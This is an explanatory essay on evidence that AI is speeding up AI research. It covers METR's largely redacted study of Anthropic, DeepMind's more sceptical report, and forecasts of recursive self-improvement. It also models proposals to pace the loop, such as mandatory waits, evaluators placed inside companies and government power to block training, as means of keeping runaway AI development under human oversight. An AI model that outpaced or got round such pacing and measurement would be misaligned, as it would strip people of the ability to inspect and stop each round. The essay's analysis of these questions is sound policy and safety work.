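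Code is a poor proxy for research. A reader of an analysis by Kwa reasoned that if researchers spent half their time on work other than coding, and that work could not speed up, useful code could at most double. An eightfold rise means that the other work sped up too, or that people now write code they would not previously have thought worth writing.

Google DeepMind was more sceptical in its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organizational investment.

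Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. The two statements may describe different months, or Kavukcuoglu may have counted any help from AI, even help that leaves the overall pace unchanged. The October finding is better evidence because it is based on a capability index that the company had tracked over time and that had risen at a steady rate.

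### METR's study of Anthropic

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. Staff from the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks there, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that an index combining many benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck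 in the year ahead (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

Outsiders cannot check most of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep other developers from using it. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

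The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offered another explanation for the public part of the data. OpenAI's progress on such benchmarks roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it released its first models with reasoning training. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount about a year later, so reasoning training may explain that too. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. It disagrees with nostalgebraist about why the faster pace has continued, and most of the evidence on that is secret.

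In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, calculated how much more productive AI would have to make researchers to double the pace of overall progress. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better software, so if computing power grows no faster than before, software must improve two to three times as fast. If chips for experiments matter as much as researchers' labour, software progress rises only with the square root of labour productivity, so labour must become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raised this to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12, but people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up, and the similarity between the two estimates may be a coincidence.

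The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a threshold. In August the company published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document. METR's confidence interval is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

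Even a confirmed doubling of the pace of progress would not show that *r* is above 1. Suppose capability used to double every 12 months, and switching the research to AI cuts this to six. If *r* is 1.5, the next three doublings take 4.8, 3.8 and 3 months. If *r* is 0.7, they take 8.1, 10.9 and 14.6 months, and progress is soon slower than before the switch. Both cases begin with the same twofold jump, but they differ in whether the pace keeps rising after AI has taken over the work, and at present AI is still taking it over. In August, by Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude generated some of the ratings behind that figure.

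### Forecasts

Benjamin Todd estimates that if the trend in Anthropic's data continues, Claude would take the lead on the company's research by mid-2027, and the research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had recently put superintelligence most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) he forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

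Patel then hosted a debate on 27 November, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil and Patel differ by more than a decade on timing, but a 20% chance within about two years is still large for an event of this kind.

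Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the faster forecasts rely on tidy benchmarks. Extrapolating from those benchmarks implies that September's best models should have completed, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam estimates that the figure for real research work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which is 133 and 177 times shorter.

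The gap is good evidence that benchmark results don't measure what AI can do alone in a laboratory, but weaker evidence about whether AI is accelerating research. An agent that fails at half of its longer tasks can still save a researcher time if its failures are easy to spot. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, where the reported speed-up is greatest.

### Proposals to slow the loop

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called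 for a slowdown the same month, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined a law for the leading companies. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

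Suppose the wait lasts 75 days, applies before every doubling, and stops all work on the next model until it ends.

| *r* | Ten doublings without a wait | Ten doublings with a wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 26 months | 51 months |
| 1 | 60 months | 85 months |
| 0.7 | 321 months | 346 months |

The wait adds the same 25 months in each case, so it nearly doubles the total time when the loop is running away and barely changes it when the loop is slowing on its own. It also prevents the infinitely many doublings in 29 months, because no round can be shorter than the wait. But it leaves *r* unchanged. At *r* = 1.5, each round's work still takes 79% as long as the previous round's. To lower the gain, a rule would have to change the research itself, for example by limiting the chips available for experiments.

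The wait mainly gives people time to measure. The tenth round at *r* = 1.5 takes about three weeks without a wait and 14 weeks with one. METR's study of Anthropic took 78 days, so a similar study of each new model would use up the whole wait. A five-second trading pause was enough in 2010 because computers could send new orders at once, but people have to inspect a model. More time will not help if their tests measure the wrong thing. Someone must also be able to stop the next round based on the findings, and the government's power to block training would allow that.

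In practice, work would continue more slowly during the wait. If the previous model, which is half as capable, carried on with the research, it would do half the work the new model would have done. Each round would then lengthen by only about 37 days. At *r* = 1.5, from the eighth round on, the older model would finish developing the next model before the wait ended, so lawmakers would have to decide whether the rule allows that.

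OpenAI has already seen this kind of substitution. In August 2026 it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, researchers used 59% fewer chips for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models, but their increased use of chips on other models offset about 85% of that reduction.

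A company that waits alone also slows only its own loop. In Richardson's arms race, the feedback passed through both countries, so one could prevent a runaway by reacting less to the other. An AI company's loop can run without a rival, so if one company waited, another could continue at full speed. This is a reason for the letter's request for an international effort, and for Amodei's preference for a law over voluntary restraint.

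David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The charge is plausible for some parts of the plan. Large companies can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than small ones, and a wait that applies to everyone at the frontier could help the current leaders keep their position. Lawmakers could reduce this advantage by applying the rules only to the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to build. But whether the leading companies benefit from a rule does not affect whether *r* is above 1, and those companies hold most of the evidence that would help settle that question.
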